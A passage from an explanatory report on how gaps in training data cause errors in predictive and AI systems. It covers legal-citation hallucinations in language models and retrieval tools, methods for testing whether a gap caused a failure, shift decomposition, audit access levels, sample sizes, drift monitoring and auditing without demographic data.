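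A model that answers "none" more readily picks fewer wrong holdings but also misses more right ones. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked a wrong holding in only 30 per cent of the questions that had no right one, but it also answered "none" to 26 per cent of those that did. Users can get a better balance by comparing two models. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a second model of Jev's type agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 per cent of all questions, but the share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was among the options rose from 3.0 to 12.7 per cent.

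Neither of these 2026 studies compares countries, so they do not show whether the gap between Los Angeles and Sydney has closed.

### What a legal database repairs

Developers can give the model the relevant law when it answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a database for documents that match the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers using the question and the documents. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an open-book exam. If a user asks when the Supreme Court decided an obscure case, the model can copy the year from a document instead of guessing. Retrieval can therefore supply facts that appeared once or never in the training data, and laws from after the cut-off.

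Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial research tools that work this way on over 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The tools did better than GPT-4 on its own but still hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of the questions. The best of them, Lexis+ AI, answered 65 per cent of the questions accurately.

In one error on abortion law, the tool applied the test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Search systems commonly rank documents by how closely their wording matches the question, and *Casey* closely matches a question about abortion limits. The text of the 1992 opinion doesn't show that it was later overruled, so the search can return it even when the database also contains the 2022 ruling. A rule from another state, or one with an exception that applies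 only in special circumstances, can mislead the system in the same way. Magesh and colleagues add that a model may apply a general rule that appeared often in its training data, even when the retrieved document contains the exception.

A search also can't return rulings missing from its database, such as those a tribunal hasn't published. If the tribunal mainly publishes unusual cases, the tool may describe unusual outcomes as normal. There may be no ruling that settles a new question. Kalai and colleagues note that training a model on tests that reward guessing still encourages it to guess when its search fails.

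Missing documents also make false citations harder to catch. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools and asked it to find errors they had planted in excerpts from legal briefs, along with some false summaries written by older models. It found 84 per cent of the errors overall but only 53 per cent of the wrong page references, partly because page numbers are hard to find in free sources. Its overall scores imply that fewer than half of the citations it flagged were false.

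Newer models have not removed the problem. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight retrieval systems on the EU's data protection law, in English, and on Luxembourg's civil code, in French. The system that combined GPT-5 with keyword search made at least one unsupported or false claim in 20 per cent of its answers on the EU law and 8 per cent of those on the civil code. The worst systems did so in nearly half of their answers.

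The best system's share of claims with an error was almost the same for the two laws, at 1.5 and 1.2 per cent, but its answers on the EU law contained more than twice as many claims. The results therefore don't show that it handles a small country's law better. The comparison is also unreliable because Das and colleagues report that 17 per cent of the system's answers on the civil code contained a claim that the evidence contradicted, while only 8 per cent contained an unsupported or contradicted claim. The first figure should not be higher than the second, which already includes contradicted claims.

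### A citation with another case's number

False citations have been reaching courts since at least 2023, when a New York judge fined lawyers $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for relying on cases that ChatGPT had invented. Liu and colleagues describe a later case, *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, in which the plaintiff's lawyer cited a Pennsylvania ruling called *Tinch*, dated 27 March 2019, with the Westlaw number 2019 WL 1396975. That number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a ruling by a federal court in New York dated one day later.

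The mistake fits the theory of arbitrary facts. The citation has the right form, names a real court and gives a date close to that of the ruling with that number. Only the link between the name and the number is wrong, and a model can't work out that link from a rule. But the filing doesn't show whether the model had never read about *Tinch*, had read about it once, or had read about it often and confused it with something else. The lawyer could have found the error by looking up the number.

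Counts of such filings are even weaker evidence about training data. According to Demir, a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, 1,264 of them from 2026. The increase could come from wider use of AI or from judges checking more carefully, and the list leaves out false citations that nobody noticed. In 933 of these matters, someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support, which a model can do even when its training data include the authority's full text.

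## How can one tell that a gap caused a failure?

A gap caused an error if including the missing cases in the training data, with everything else unchanged, would have prevented the error or made it rarer. "Everything else" covers the inputs, the label, the training method, the rule for choosing the threshold and the way staff use the scores.

In the invented county court, the model wrongly flags 40 of every 100 mountain defendants who would have come to their hearing. Suppose that a model trained with mountain files added would wrongly flag only 10 of the same 100. If those 10 are all among the 40, the gap caused the other 30 wrong flags. To find out whether the gap caused the flag on one particular defendant, the court would score that person's file with the new model.

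Nearly every system has some gap in its training data and every system makes errors, so the two often coincide by chance, and finding both does not show that the gap caused the error. The pattern of errors may not reveal the cause either. In Essex, for example, either too much or too little training on Black faces could explain why the software recognised more Black people.

### Rival explanations

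Every explanation in the table could produce the 40 per cent in the mountains. They differ in what would happen if the court added mountain files.

| Explanation | What happens in the mountains | Effect of adding mountain files |
|---|---|---|
| Missing cases | Many people have no phone but still come, and the training data don't show this | Wrong flags become rarer |
| Wrong label | The files count late arrivals as missed hearings, and long drives make people late | The model gets better at predicting lateness |
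| Badly set threshold | The scores are correct, but many people score just above 50 | None |
| Missing input | Attendance depends on whether a bus runs that day, which the files don't record | Little |
| Noisier outcomes | Storms close the roads, so nobody can predict attendance well | Little |
| Changed use by staff | Clerks run the model before they have typed in the phone numbers | Little |

A failure may have a cause other than a gap in the training data. The hospital algorithm was trained to predict costs, which was the wrong label. Changes in staff's judgements may have contributed to the unexplained decline of Amsterdam's model. Liu, Raji and colleagues mention a large trial in which caseworkers mostly ignored a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, so better training data could hardly have improved the results.

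A technical fault can look like a change in the population. If a software update stopped sending one courthouse's phone numbers to the model, defendants there would look like people without phones. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose reproducing both kinds of change in older data with known outcomes to estimate how well the model now works and how much a repair would help. In tests with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates.

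*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) offers a way to distinguish a shortage of records from some other possible causes of failure. If developers trained the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample, and let the models vote on each person, they could divide the models' error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the recorded inputs. Bias is the error that arises because the vote differs from the best rule, for example because the model is too simple to fit the group. Variance is the error that arises because single models differ from the vote, which they do more often when a group has few records. Collecting more records of the group can reduce variance, but reducing noise requires new inputs.

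Developers can estimate how far additional records would reduce a model's error by training it on subsets of the records they already have. Suppose the error on young claimants is 30 per cent when the model learns from 250 of their records and 25 per cent when it learns from 1,000. If each quadrupling of the records halves the error that more records can remove, that removable error has fallen from 10 percentage points to 5. Adding records would then never bring the total error below 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues warn that this limit is often hard to estimate from samples of a realistic size.

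Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tested several rival explanations in US credit scoring, using credit reports on 50 million people. They measured how well a widely used score predicted later default among mortgage applicants, and found that its AUROC was 7 to 9 per cent lower for minority and low-income applicants than for others. To include rejected applicants, who had no mortgage to repay, they looked at defaults on other debts, such as car loans.

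If the score did worse on these groups because it was fitted to the majority, separate models for each group should have narrowed the difference. They barely narrowed it, and giving the groups more weight didn't help much either. Differences in the credit files, such as few loans, short histories or past defaults, explained about half of it. The problem was therefore too little information about each borrower rather than too few borrowers. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making the scores equally precise across groups would reduce the disparities in approval rates by up to half.

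### Retraining with the missing cases added

The most direct test is to fill the gap and check whether the model still fails. The court collects mountain files, retrains the model by the same method, and compares the old and new models on mountain cases that neither was trained on. This test works only if the added files are typical of the missing ones and their outcomes are correct.

The test also needs a control. If the court adds 1,000 mountain files, it should train another model with 1,000 extra city files, because any additional data might help. It should also train each version several times, because one model of each kind would be weaker evidence. As *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains, different subsets of the same data produce different models. If 20 models trained without the mountain files have false-flag rates of 36 to 44 per cent, and 20 trained with them have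 rates of 8 to 13 per cent, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, ran a simple version of this test with US census data. They trained a model only on people aged 25 or under to predict whether a person had a job. It was right for 66 per cent of the general population, and for 73 per cent after they retrained it on more data from all ages. Some of the 7-point improvement may come from the larger amount of data.

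*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which models trained on 20,000 Californians predicted whether people in Puerto Rico earned more than $50,000. Adding 250 randomly chosen Puerto Rican records to the training data helped less than adding 250 from the people whose incomes seemed to follow the pattern most different from California's, mainly graduates in business and education jobs. The kind of record therefore mattered as well as the number.

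Few real cases meet this standard. Microsoft's software became much more accurate on darker-skinned women, but the company had changed its classifier along with its data, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone. When outcomes are known only for released defendants, a problem called selective labels, a court could run the full test only by releasing some of the defendants it now detains.

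### Removing comparable cases

When researchers cannot obtain the missing cases, they can create a similar gap on purpose. Suppose the county has good files from a farming district on the plains. The developers train one model with these files and one without them. If wrong flags on the plains rise from 12 to 38 per cent without the files, the test shows that a gap of this kind can produce an error of this size.

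The court can apply the result to the mountains only if it assumes that the plains and the mountains differ from the city in similar ways. If the rate on the plains hardly changes, the mountain gap may be harmless, or people on the plains may behave more like city people than people in the mountains do.

Removing a group from the training data may do little damage. Liu, Wang and colleagues took five datasets often used in fairness research, including the COMPAS data on US defendants. They trained models only on the largest group by sex and race, then tested them on the smallest. These models made only a few more errors than the best models for the smallest group. This is a reason not to assume that a missing demographic group explains a failure. But where the smallest group has few records, its own best model may be poor, and doing nearly as well as that model is then weak evidence that the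 removal did little damage.

### Tracing a score and measuring distance

Some methods estimate how a particular score would change if developers removed certain training records. For a mountain defendant without a phone, such a method might show that the score depends on the records of 150 city defendants who also had no phone and missed their hearings. The court would learn that the score is based on city defendants, but not how records from mountain defendants would have changed it, because these methods can only assess records that are in the training data. The estimates also rely on approximations, since retraining a large model without each record in turn would take too much computation, and these approximations can be poor for neural networks.

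A still weaker test is whether the model makes more errors on cases that are less like its training data. If it wrongly flags 10 per cent of the defendants who most resemble the city files and 40 per cent of those who resemble them least, a gap is a plausible cause. The test works only if similarity is measured on the facts that matter and unusual cases are not harder for some other reason. Unusual files are often incomplete or complicated, which would make them hard to score however many the training data contained.

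Measuring distance also doesn't detect cases that look the same but turn out differently. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports an experiment that left the inputs in ten datasets unchanged but swapped the outcomes around. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, yet a warning system that used only the inputs hardly reacted on nine of the ten datasets. A court that began sending reminders would have the same problem, because its defendants would look just as they did before.

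### Splitting a drop in performance

Cai and colleagues developed a method that divides a drop in performance into three parts:

- Harder but familiar cases: the system meets more of the cases that were already difficult in the training data.
- A changed link: cases with the same recorded facts have different outcomes.
- Unfamiliar cases: the system meets cases that were rare or absent in the training data.

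The difficulty is that one can compare outcomes in two places only for kinds of people who live in both. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared mix of cases. If a kind of case makes up a share p of the training data and q of the cases in use, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to

p × q / (p + q)

The weight is large only if the kind is common in both places, and zero if it is absent from either.

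Suppose the county installs its model in a fruit-growing town where 30 per cent of defendants are seasonal pickers, a group absent from the city's files. The shares and error rates in the table are invented. The error rate is the share of predictions that are wrong.

| Kind of defendant | Share in city | Share in town | Share in shared mix | Error in city | Error in town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
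| Resident, no earlier missed hearing | 60% | 30% | 50% | 10% | 12% |
| Resident, earlier missed hearing | 40% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 36% |
| Seasonal picker | 0% | 30% | 0% | Unknown | 50% |
| All | | | | 18% | 33% |

The overall error rate rises by 15 points, from 18 per cent in the city to 33 per cent in the town. On the shared mix of cases, it would be 20 per cent with the city's error rates and 24 per cent with the town's. Harder but familiar cases therefore account for 2 points of the rise (20 − 18), the changed link for 4 (24 − 20), and unfamiliar cases for 9 (33 − 24).

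Real records have too many combinations of facts for such a table. Cai and colleagues instead train a second model to predict whether a case comes from the training data or from deployment. They give the most weight to cases that could plausibly have come from either.

Each part suggests a different repair, and Cai and colleagues tried these on the census data. When people under 25 were overrepresented but older people were still included, reweighting raised accuracy from 69 to 80 per cent. When older people were absent, the method identified unfamiliar cases as the problem, which suggested collecting new data. For a changed link, they trained a model on West Virginian data without information on education and used it in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Accuracy was 70 per cent in West Virginia and 61 per cent in Maryland. Adding education to the West Virginian data raised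 accuracy in Maryland to 70 per cent, without any training data from Maryland.

The split alone does not prove that the gap caused the failure. In the fruit-growing town, the model is wrong about half of the pickers. If attendance among pickers is very hard to predict, a model trained on thousands of their files might still be wrong about 45 per cent of them. Adding the files would then remove only 1.5 of the 9 points. The method also needs recorded outcomes from the place where the model is used, and a court has these only for the people it releases.

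The sizes of the parts depend somewhat on the definition of the shared mix. If the weight were the smaller of the two shares, the three parts in the example would be 3.4, 4.3 and 7.3 points. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions did not depend much on this choice.

The method also can't show whether the link is different for pickers, because the city has no pickers to compare them with. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual measure of a changed link has no definite value for such cases. The paper's alternative measure pairs each new case with similar training cases and compares the outcomes. For the pickers, the result would depend on which city residents count as similar.

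Average accuracy can hide a large drop in one group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is 85 per cent accurate at one hospital and 83 per cent accurate at another, though its accuracy may fall by far more than 2 points for some patients. The paper's method tests whether any sizeable subgroup had a large drop, whether the cause was a change in the mix of cases or in the link between inputs and outcomes, and which inputs could explain it.

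Finding a cause by elimination is riskier. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) describes a check for credit models that tests first for a change in the mix of borrowers, then for a shift in the inputs, and attributes whatever remains to deterioration of the model itself. But a technical fault or a change in how staff record defaults could also account for part of the remainder.

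### Which part is usually largest?

Liu, Wang and colleagues applied the three-part method to models trained in one place or year and used in another. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 of these pairs of settings, and in 87 per cent of those 169, a changed link accounted for over half of the drop. The table gives some of their examples, including one with a smaller drop.

| Prediction | Trained on | Used on | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed link |
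|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Length of taxi rides | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severity of road accidents | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Mostly younger Californians | Mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

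The researchers created the last example by changing the mix of ages within one state.

They suspect that missing inputs cause many of the changed links. In the Puerto Rican case, when they added a record of how well each person spoke English, the drop shrank from about 10 points to about 2. Adding the same input made no significant difference when they used the Californian model in South Dakota.

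A 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covered eight datasets and again found changed links to be the most common type of shift. It also found that training methods designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) found, across 7,650 pairs, that changed links are more common in tables than in images, since a picture usually contains everything needed to label it.

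These studies share much of their census data, so their results are not independent. Most of the pairs also compare US states, which contain largely the same kinds of people, so large losses from unfamiliar cases were unlikely. The results may not apply to a system like Rotterdam's, with its 52 young people. None of the studies covers welfare checks or bail. According to *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026), changes in the mix and in the link usually occur together in healthcare and are hard to diagnose.

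### Disputes over a system that underperformed

A company that buys a disappointing system may have to prove the cause in court. Scott (2025), in *When Predictive AI Fails in the Wild*, imagines a clothing retailer that buys a tool to recommend sizes and finds that customers who use it return many of their purchases. The retailer blames the tool, but the vendor replies that the retailer's customers differed from those in the training data, and that people return clothes for many reasons besides size.

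The vendor is using a training-data gap as a defence, but the retailer could use the same gap to support its claim. Scott argues that which side the gap helps depends on what the vendor promised. A vendor that promised a fixed model, tested under stated conditions, has a better defence if the customers or the stock later changed. If it promised a system suitable for live use, watching for such changes may have been part of the service. A vendor that knew the stock changed every season would struggle to argue that the change was unexpected.

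Scott distinguishes six possible failures: poor development, a test that was too easy, the wrong target, faulty installation, a lack of monitoring, and business conditions unrelated to the model. Several may occur together. For example, if the training data lacked swimwear, development was at fault, but a test on a random sample of the same sales would also have been too easy to reveal the gap. Lawyers should therefore ask for descriptions of the training data, test reports and the history of model versions. They also need logs of what each customer saw, because a website that displayed "medium" when the model recommended "large" would have failed with any training data.

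Scott writes in a shorter essay, *When AI Performance Becomes a Legal Dispute*, that a live experiment is often the cleanest evidence of what a tool did. For example, customers who choose to use a retailer's sizing tool may be harder to fit than others, so the retailer should decide at random who sees it. If 10,000 customers see the tool and return 3,000 items, while 10,000 others don't see it and return 2,800, the tool caused about 200 additional returns.

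To tell whether the missing swimwear data was the cause, the retailer would also need a version of the tool trained with that data, and a second experiment comparing the two versions. Running old orders through the new version would show which recommendations change, but not whether customers would have kept the clothes.

The damages depend on what the court compares the outcome with. Compared with having no tool, the retailer had 200 extra returns. If the vendor had promised that customers would return only 25 per cent of 10,000 items, there were 500 more returns than promised. If the version trained with swimwear would have led to 2,900 returns, the gap caused 100 of the returns. Scott adds that a sizing tool may also raise sales by giving hesitant customers the confidence to buy, so the retailer could have gained overall even though returns rose.

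## What can an audit detect, and with how much access?

Retraining a model with the missing cases requires the original data, the code, and outcomes for the new cases, and outsiders rarely get all three. Most audits, meaning structured examinations of a system against stated criteria, have less to work with. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), a company's own staff may see a model's internals and its training process, while outside researchers often see only what the deployed system produces. But outsiders may notice problems in real use that never come up in the company's tests.

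The table lists five levels of access, each adding to the one above it. "Errors" means the auditor can see that the system does badly but not why. "Gap" means the auditor can see what is missing from the training data but not whether it matters. "Cause" means the auditor can test whether the gap produces the errors.

| Access | Missing group | Missing outcomes | Missing place or period | Missing variable | Wrong proportions |
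|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Hint | Nothing | Hint | Nothing | Hint |
| Outputs and outcomes | Errors | Hint | Errors | Errors | Errors |
| Summary of the training data | Errors and gap | Gap | Errors and gap | Errors and gap | Errors and gap |
| Full data, model and code | Cause | Gap | Cause | Cause, if the agency's files hold the fact | Cause |
| Authority to check cases at random | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause, if the checkers record the fact | Cause |

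Access does not always grow in this order. The journalists who investigated Rotterdam, for example, had the model itself but no outcomes.

### What each level adds

With outputs only, an auditor of the invented county court might learn that the system flags 20 per cent of city defendants and 44 per cent of mountain defendants. The auditor couldn't tell whether the model is wrong about mountain defendants or more of them really do miss hearings. Submitting invented files would reveal a little more. If deleting the phone number from a file makes the score jump, the model penalises people without phones, but the penalty may be justified. Some auditors have to rebuild the model before they can try this, as the French non-profit La Quadrature du Net did in 2023 with a family-benefits fraud model, according to *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025).

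An auditor who knows the outcomes can calculate error rates from four counts for each group, known as a confusion matrix: the people the system rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly passed over and wrongly passed over. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only these counts when it examined the tax office's fraud model for childcare benefits in 2021, and its analysis was later used in court as evidence of indirect discrimination. In the county court, the counts would reveal the excess of wrong flags in the mountains. If the auditor also had the scores, they could check whether the scores were too high or too low, which would expose a training set with the wrong proportions. But a wrong label or a missing input could still explain the errors in the mountains.

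With a summary of the training data, an auditor can look for the gap directly by comparing the data with a population register. The auditor divides a group's share of the training data by its share of the people the system scores, so a ratio of 1 means the group is represented proportionately. For people under 27 in Rotterdam, the ratio is 0.06. A group with a ratio of 1 can still have too few records. For example, a group that makes up 1 per cent of both the training data and the people scored has only 100 records in a training set of 10,000. Totals for single traits can also hide a missing combination. If half of 10,000 files describe women and 5 per cent describe people under 21, the files could include 250 women under 21 or none.

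A useful summary also gives the dates and places covered, the share of cases with each label, the list of inputs, and how cases entered the data. Without that last item, an auditor with this level of access may not notice selective labels.

Full access lets the auditor run the retraining experiments and check the paperwork, which in Rotterdam's case was wrong about age. But even the complete data contain no outcomes for people who were never investigated. To learn those outcomes, the auditor needs the authority to have cases checked at random.

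### Random checks on Dutch students

Random checks at DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, show what such checks can add to an audit and how easily the sample can be too small. From 2012 to 2023, DUO scored students who received a grant for living away from their parents, and staff used the scores to help choose whom to visit at home. The system had no training data, because people wrote the scoring rules, which used only type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. But DUO's records of visits still have selective labels, because staff chose whom to visit.

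DUO had also checked students at random, 387 of them in 2014 and 293 in 2017. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report that DUO commissioned, found misuse of the grant among 3.6 and 3.8 per cent of these students, compared with 38.9 per cent in the usual process in 2014 and 35.3 per cent in 2019. The process as a whole was therefore far better than random selection at finding misuse. The random samples did not consistently support two of the three criteria, education and age, but did support some of the distance categories. However, the samples contained only about 14 and 11 cases of misuse, and Algorithm Audit notes that a larger sample could change the result for education.

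The random samples were also too small to show whether students with a non-European migration background misused the grant more often than others. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports that 86 per cent of the students whom DUO found misusing the grant in 2014 had such a background, compared with 22 per cent of all recipients. The addendum's counts imply that visits to these students found misuse about 60 per cent of the time, and visits to other students about 17 per cent. Either a real difference in misuse or the way staff picked addresses could produce those figures. A random sample of 387 would include about 85 students with a non-European background, of whom perhaps three would have misused the grant.

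The addendum concludes that the large amount of misuse found in this group was mostly due to excessive checking. It also acknowledges that the data can't show whether the group misused the grant more often than others. If the data can't show that, they also can't show how much of the misuse found was due to excessive checking.

### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to tell an error rate of 10 per cent in one group from 15 per cent in another. The usual standards are a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when the rates are equal and an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real difference, which statisticians call the test's power. The number of cases needed in each group is then about

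(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent and 0.84 from the 80 per cent. With rates of 0.10 and 0.15 the result is about 680. If the smaller group forms 2 per cent of all cases, a random sample needs some 34,000 cases to include 680 of its members.

The auditor can save some effort by comparing the small group with everyone else. A sample of 20,000 estimates the majority's rate of 10 per cent almost exactly, so about 400 members of the small group are enough for the comparison. Sampling the small group more heavily saves much more effort, but is possible only if the agency knows who belongs to it.

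Many error rates are calculated from only some of the cases. The miss rate, for example, uses only people who missed their hearing. If 20 per cent of defendants miss theirs, the auditor needs 3,400 defendants from each group to get 680 who did. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of audit methods on simulated patients, likewise treats the number of ill people in a group as the group's effective size for measuring missed cases. Counting records can also overstate how many people a sample includes. In one comparison by race in *Same Model, Different People* (2026), the groups had 43 and 31 hospital records with the outcome, from only 38 and 24 patients.

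Finding no errors in a small group is weak evidence that the error rate is low. If an auditor finds no errors in 52 cases, the number of training records Rotterdam had for young people, the true error rate could still be near 6 per cent. At an error rate of 5.6 per cent, the chance that all 52 cases are correct is 0.944⁵², or about one in twenty.

Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. If a system flags half of all people, it would flag every member of a four-person group by chance one time in sixteen, which is too often to meet the usual standard of one in twenty. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this boundary for different group sizes and overall rates.

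Zaccour and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by simulating audits of two models, one predicting which of 25,835 people on parole in Georgia would reoffend and the other predicting public health insurance coverage in New York. Estimates of the difference between racial groups became much less reliable with fewer than 1,000 cases. In one parole example, the true flag rates differed by 7 percentage points, yet the wrong group had the higher rate in more than 10 per cent of samples of 1,000 and 25 per cent of samples of 500. Sampling error alone should reverse the result in only about 1 per cent of samples of 1,000, so their procedure, which also varied the split between training and audit data, probably added to the instability.

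Auditors often reduce such estimates to a pass or a fail, which can hide the uncertainty. *Same Model, Different People* describes an experiment that tested the same models under different numerical settings, such as lower precision, and checked whether the gap between groups stayed under 5 percentage points. Sampling error alone left 17 of the 60 verdicts uncertain. Six of those 17 changed with the settings, and none of the other 43 did.

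*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a disparity that chance can't explain. If the estimated gap is 10 points and the plausible range runs from 2 to 18, the score is 2. If the range runs from −3 to 23, the score is zero. The score keeps developers from trying to fix differences that are only noise. But a score of zero can mean either that the groups fare equally well or that the auditor had too few cases to tell, so a report should give the range as well.

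### Automatic searches for badly served subgroups

An auditor who compares only men with women and old with young may miss a problem among young women. Checking every combination by hand soon becomes impractical, so researchers have written programs that search for subgroups with unusual results.

In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) applied a clustering program to DUO's scores for 214,599 students from 2014. The program starts with all the students in one cluster and splits them by their recorded characteristics. It then keeps splitting the cluster with the most varied results until further splits would make the clusters too small. The researchers built the clusters from 80 per cent of the data and tested the differences on the other 20 per cent, because a search always finds some differences in the data used to build the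 clusters.

The program found three clusters, in which DUO's rules had rated 3, 19 and 50 per cent of students as high risk. Students in the worst-affected cluster were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. An estimated 41 per cent of them had a non-European migration background, compared with 17 and 10 per cent in the other two clusters.

This is a weaker test of the program than it seems. The program built its clusters from the same three characteristics that DUO's rules used, so it was almost bound to rediscover the rules, which an auditor could have read directly. The link to migration came from separate government statistics. The search also covered only unequal flagging, not unequal errors, because DUO had outcomes for just 3,179 students.

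Testing many subgroups increases the risk of false alarms. An auditor who tests 20 subgroups at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and no real differences exist. The simplest correction, which Holstege and colleagues used, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, this raises the number of cases needed to tell a rate of 10 per cent from one of 15 per cent from about 680 per group to about 1,300.

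The choice of test also matters. *FairTree* (2026) evaluates another automatic search in simulations with 500 cases. One of the search's two tests reliably found a difference even when the badly served group made up only a fifth of the cases, while the other seldom did.

An audit that examines the wrong features may miss real problems without any warning. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic to tell whether unequal errors came from inputs, such as insurance status, that stand in for a social group, or from faulty labels. It was right in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong list of stand-in inputs, it found none of 48 real problems and gave no sign of failure. They conclude that a clean audit has three possible explanations, which all produce the same printed result: the system treats the groups equally, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group was too small.

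### Tests for drift after launch

An audit before launch can't cover later changes, so an agency has to repeat some tests. The quickest is to compare new inputs with the training data. If 5 per cent of the court's old files lack a phone number and 20 per cent of this month's do, the court can see without waiting for any hearings that its caseload or record-keeping has changed. But this test can't detect concept drift, which can leave the inputs unchanged.

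Detecting concept drift requires outcome data, and monthly error rates are noisy. With 50 defendants a month who come to court, chance can move a false positive rate of 10 per cent by about 8 points either way. A common remedy is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method, which adds up small excesses over time. Suppose the court expects a rate of 10 per cent and tolerates 2 points more. Each month it adds the rate minus 12 to a running total, which it resets to zero if it turns negative. Rates of 11, 16, 17 and 15 per cent give totals of 0, 4, 9 and 12. If the alarm level is 10, the alarm sounds in the fourth month, even though each month's rate was within the range chance could produce.

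A lower alarm level catches changes sooner but causes more false alarms. Roy and colleagues applied the method to differences in error rates between groups of simulated patients. At their standard setting, it raised 27 false alarms and missed 8 real changes. Whether it raised a false alarm or missed a change depended much more on the random draw of patients than on the disease, so an alarm level that works at one hospital may not work at another. Because all the patients were simulated, these results are weak evidence of how often real monitors fail.

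### When nobody records who belongs to a group

These comparisons between groups all require the auditor to know who is in which group. Tomar (2025) writes in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* that most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data. They may never have collected it, people may decline to give it, or the records may conflict. European privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion and health, though not on age or gender. Journalists reported that about 97 per cent of the students whom lawyers were defending against DUO had a migration background. The responsible minister could not confirm this, and told parliament that DUO held no data that directly showed a student's background, in answers published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official gazette site.

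Auditors can get around this by asking a body that already has the data. DUO sent its records to Statistics Netherlands, which has records of where people and their parents were born. It returned totals for 1,401 groups of students, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten. The totals showed that DUO's rules rated students with a non-European background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin, and that staff selected them for a home visit 6.2 times as often.

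Rounding hardly affects percentages for large groups, but it can make those for small groups very imprecise. In 2019, for example, DUO selected about 40 students with an unknown risk score for a check, and about 30 of them had a non-European background. Because both counts are rounded to the nearest ten, the true share could be anywhere from 57 per cent (25 of 44) to 97 per cent (34 of 35).

Auditors without such help often guess a person's group from a name and address. The guesses are wrong more often for some people than for others. If a program identifies members of a minority mainly by their neighbourhood, it will miss those who live elsewhere, who may be richer and have fewer errors in their files. The measured disparity then mixes the effect of ethnicity with the effects of neighbourhood and income. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds, for similar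 reasons, that the errors in guessed race are not merely random. It recommends treating the results of such audits as a diagnostic, not a definitive measure of discrimination.

A more cautious method calculates the full range of results that the known totals allow. Suppose that 1,000 people from one district came to court and the system wrongly flagged 100 of them. Public statistics show that 600 of the 1,000 belong to a minority. The minority could have received all of the wrong flags or none, so its false positive rate lies between 0 and 16.7 per cent. In a district where 950 of the 1,000 belong to the minority, at least 50 of the 100 wrong flags must have gone to its members, and the range narrows to 5.3 to 10.5 per cent. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) develops a method of this type for combining an organisation's records with public data. The people who go to court may differ from the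 district's residents, which would make the true range wider.

Sometimes an auditor doesn't need to know people's demographic group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of such methods, gives the example of software that detects abusive comments, where the writer's dialect may matter more than their ethnicity. In the county court, the auditor would find the problem faster by comparing people with and without phones than by comparing ethnic groups. But a discrimination case usually depends on evidence about the protected group itself.

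Auditors can also blame missing group labels for instability that has other causes. Tomar simulated audits that used US census data to compare several ways of making a model fairer and recommend one. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels from the training process changed the recommendation in 37.3 per cent of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a new random starting point changed it in 53.8 per cent. Tomar therefore wants auditors to publish the second figure along with the first. The experiment used all the labels to measure the results, so it does not show that an audit can work without any.

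### Tests that an agency runs for outsiders

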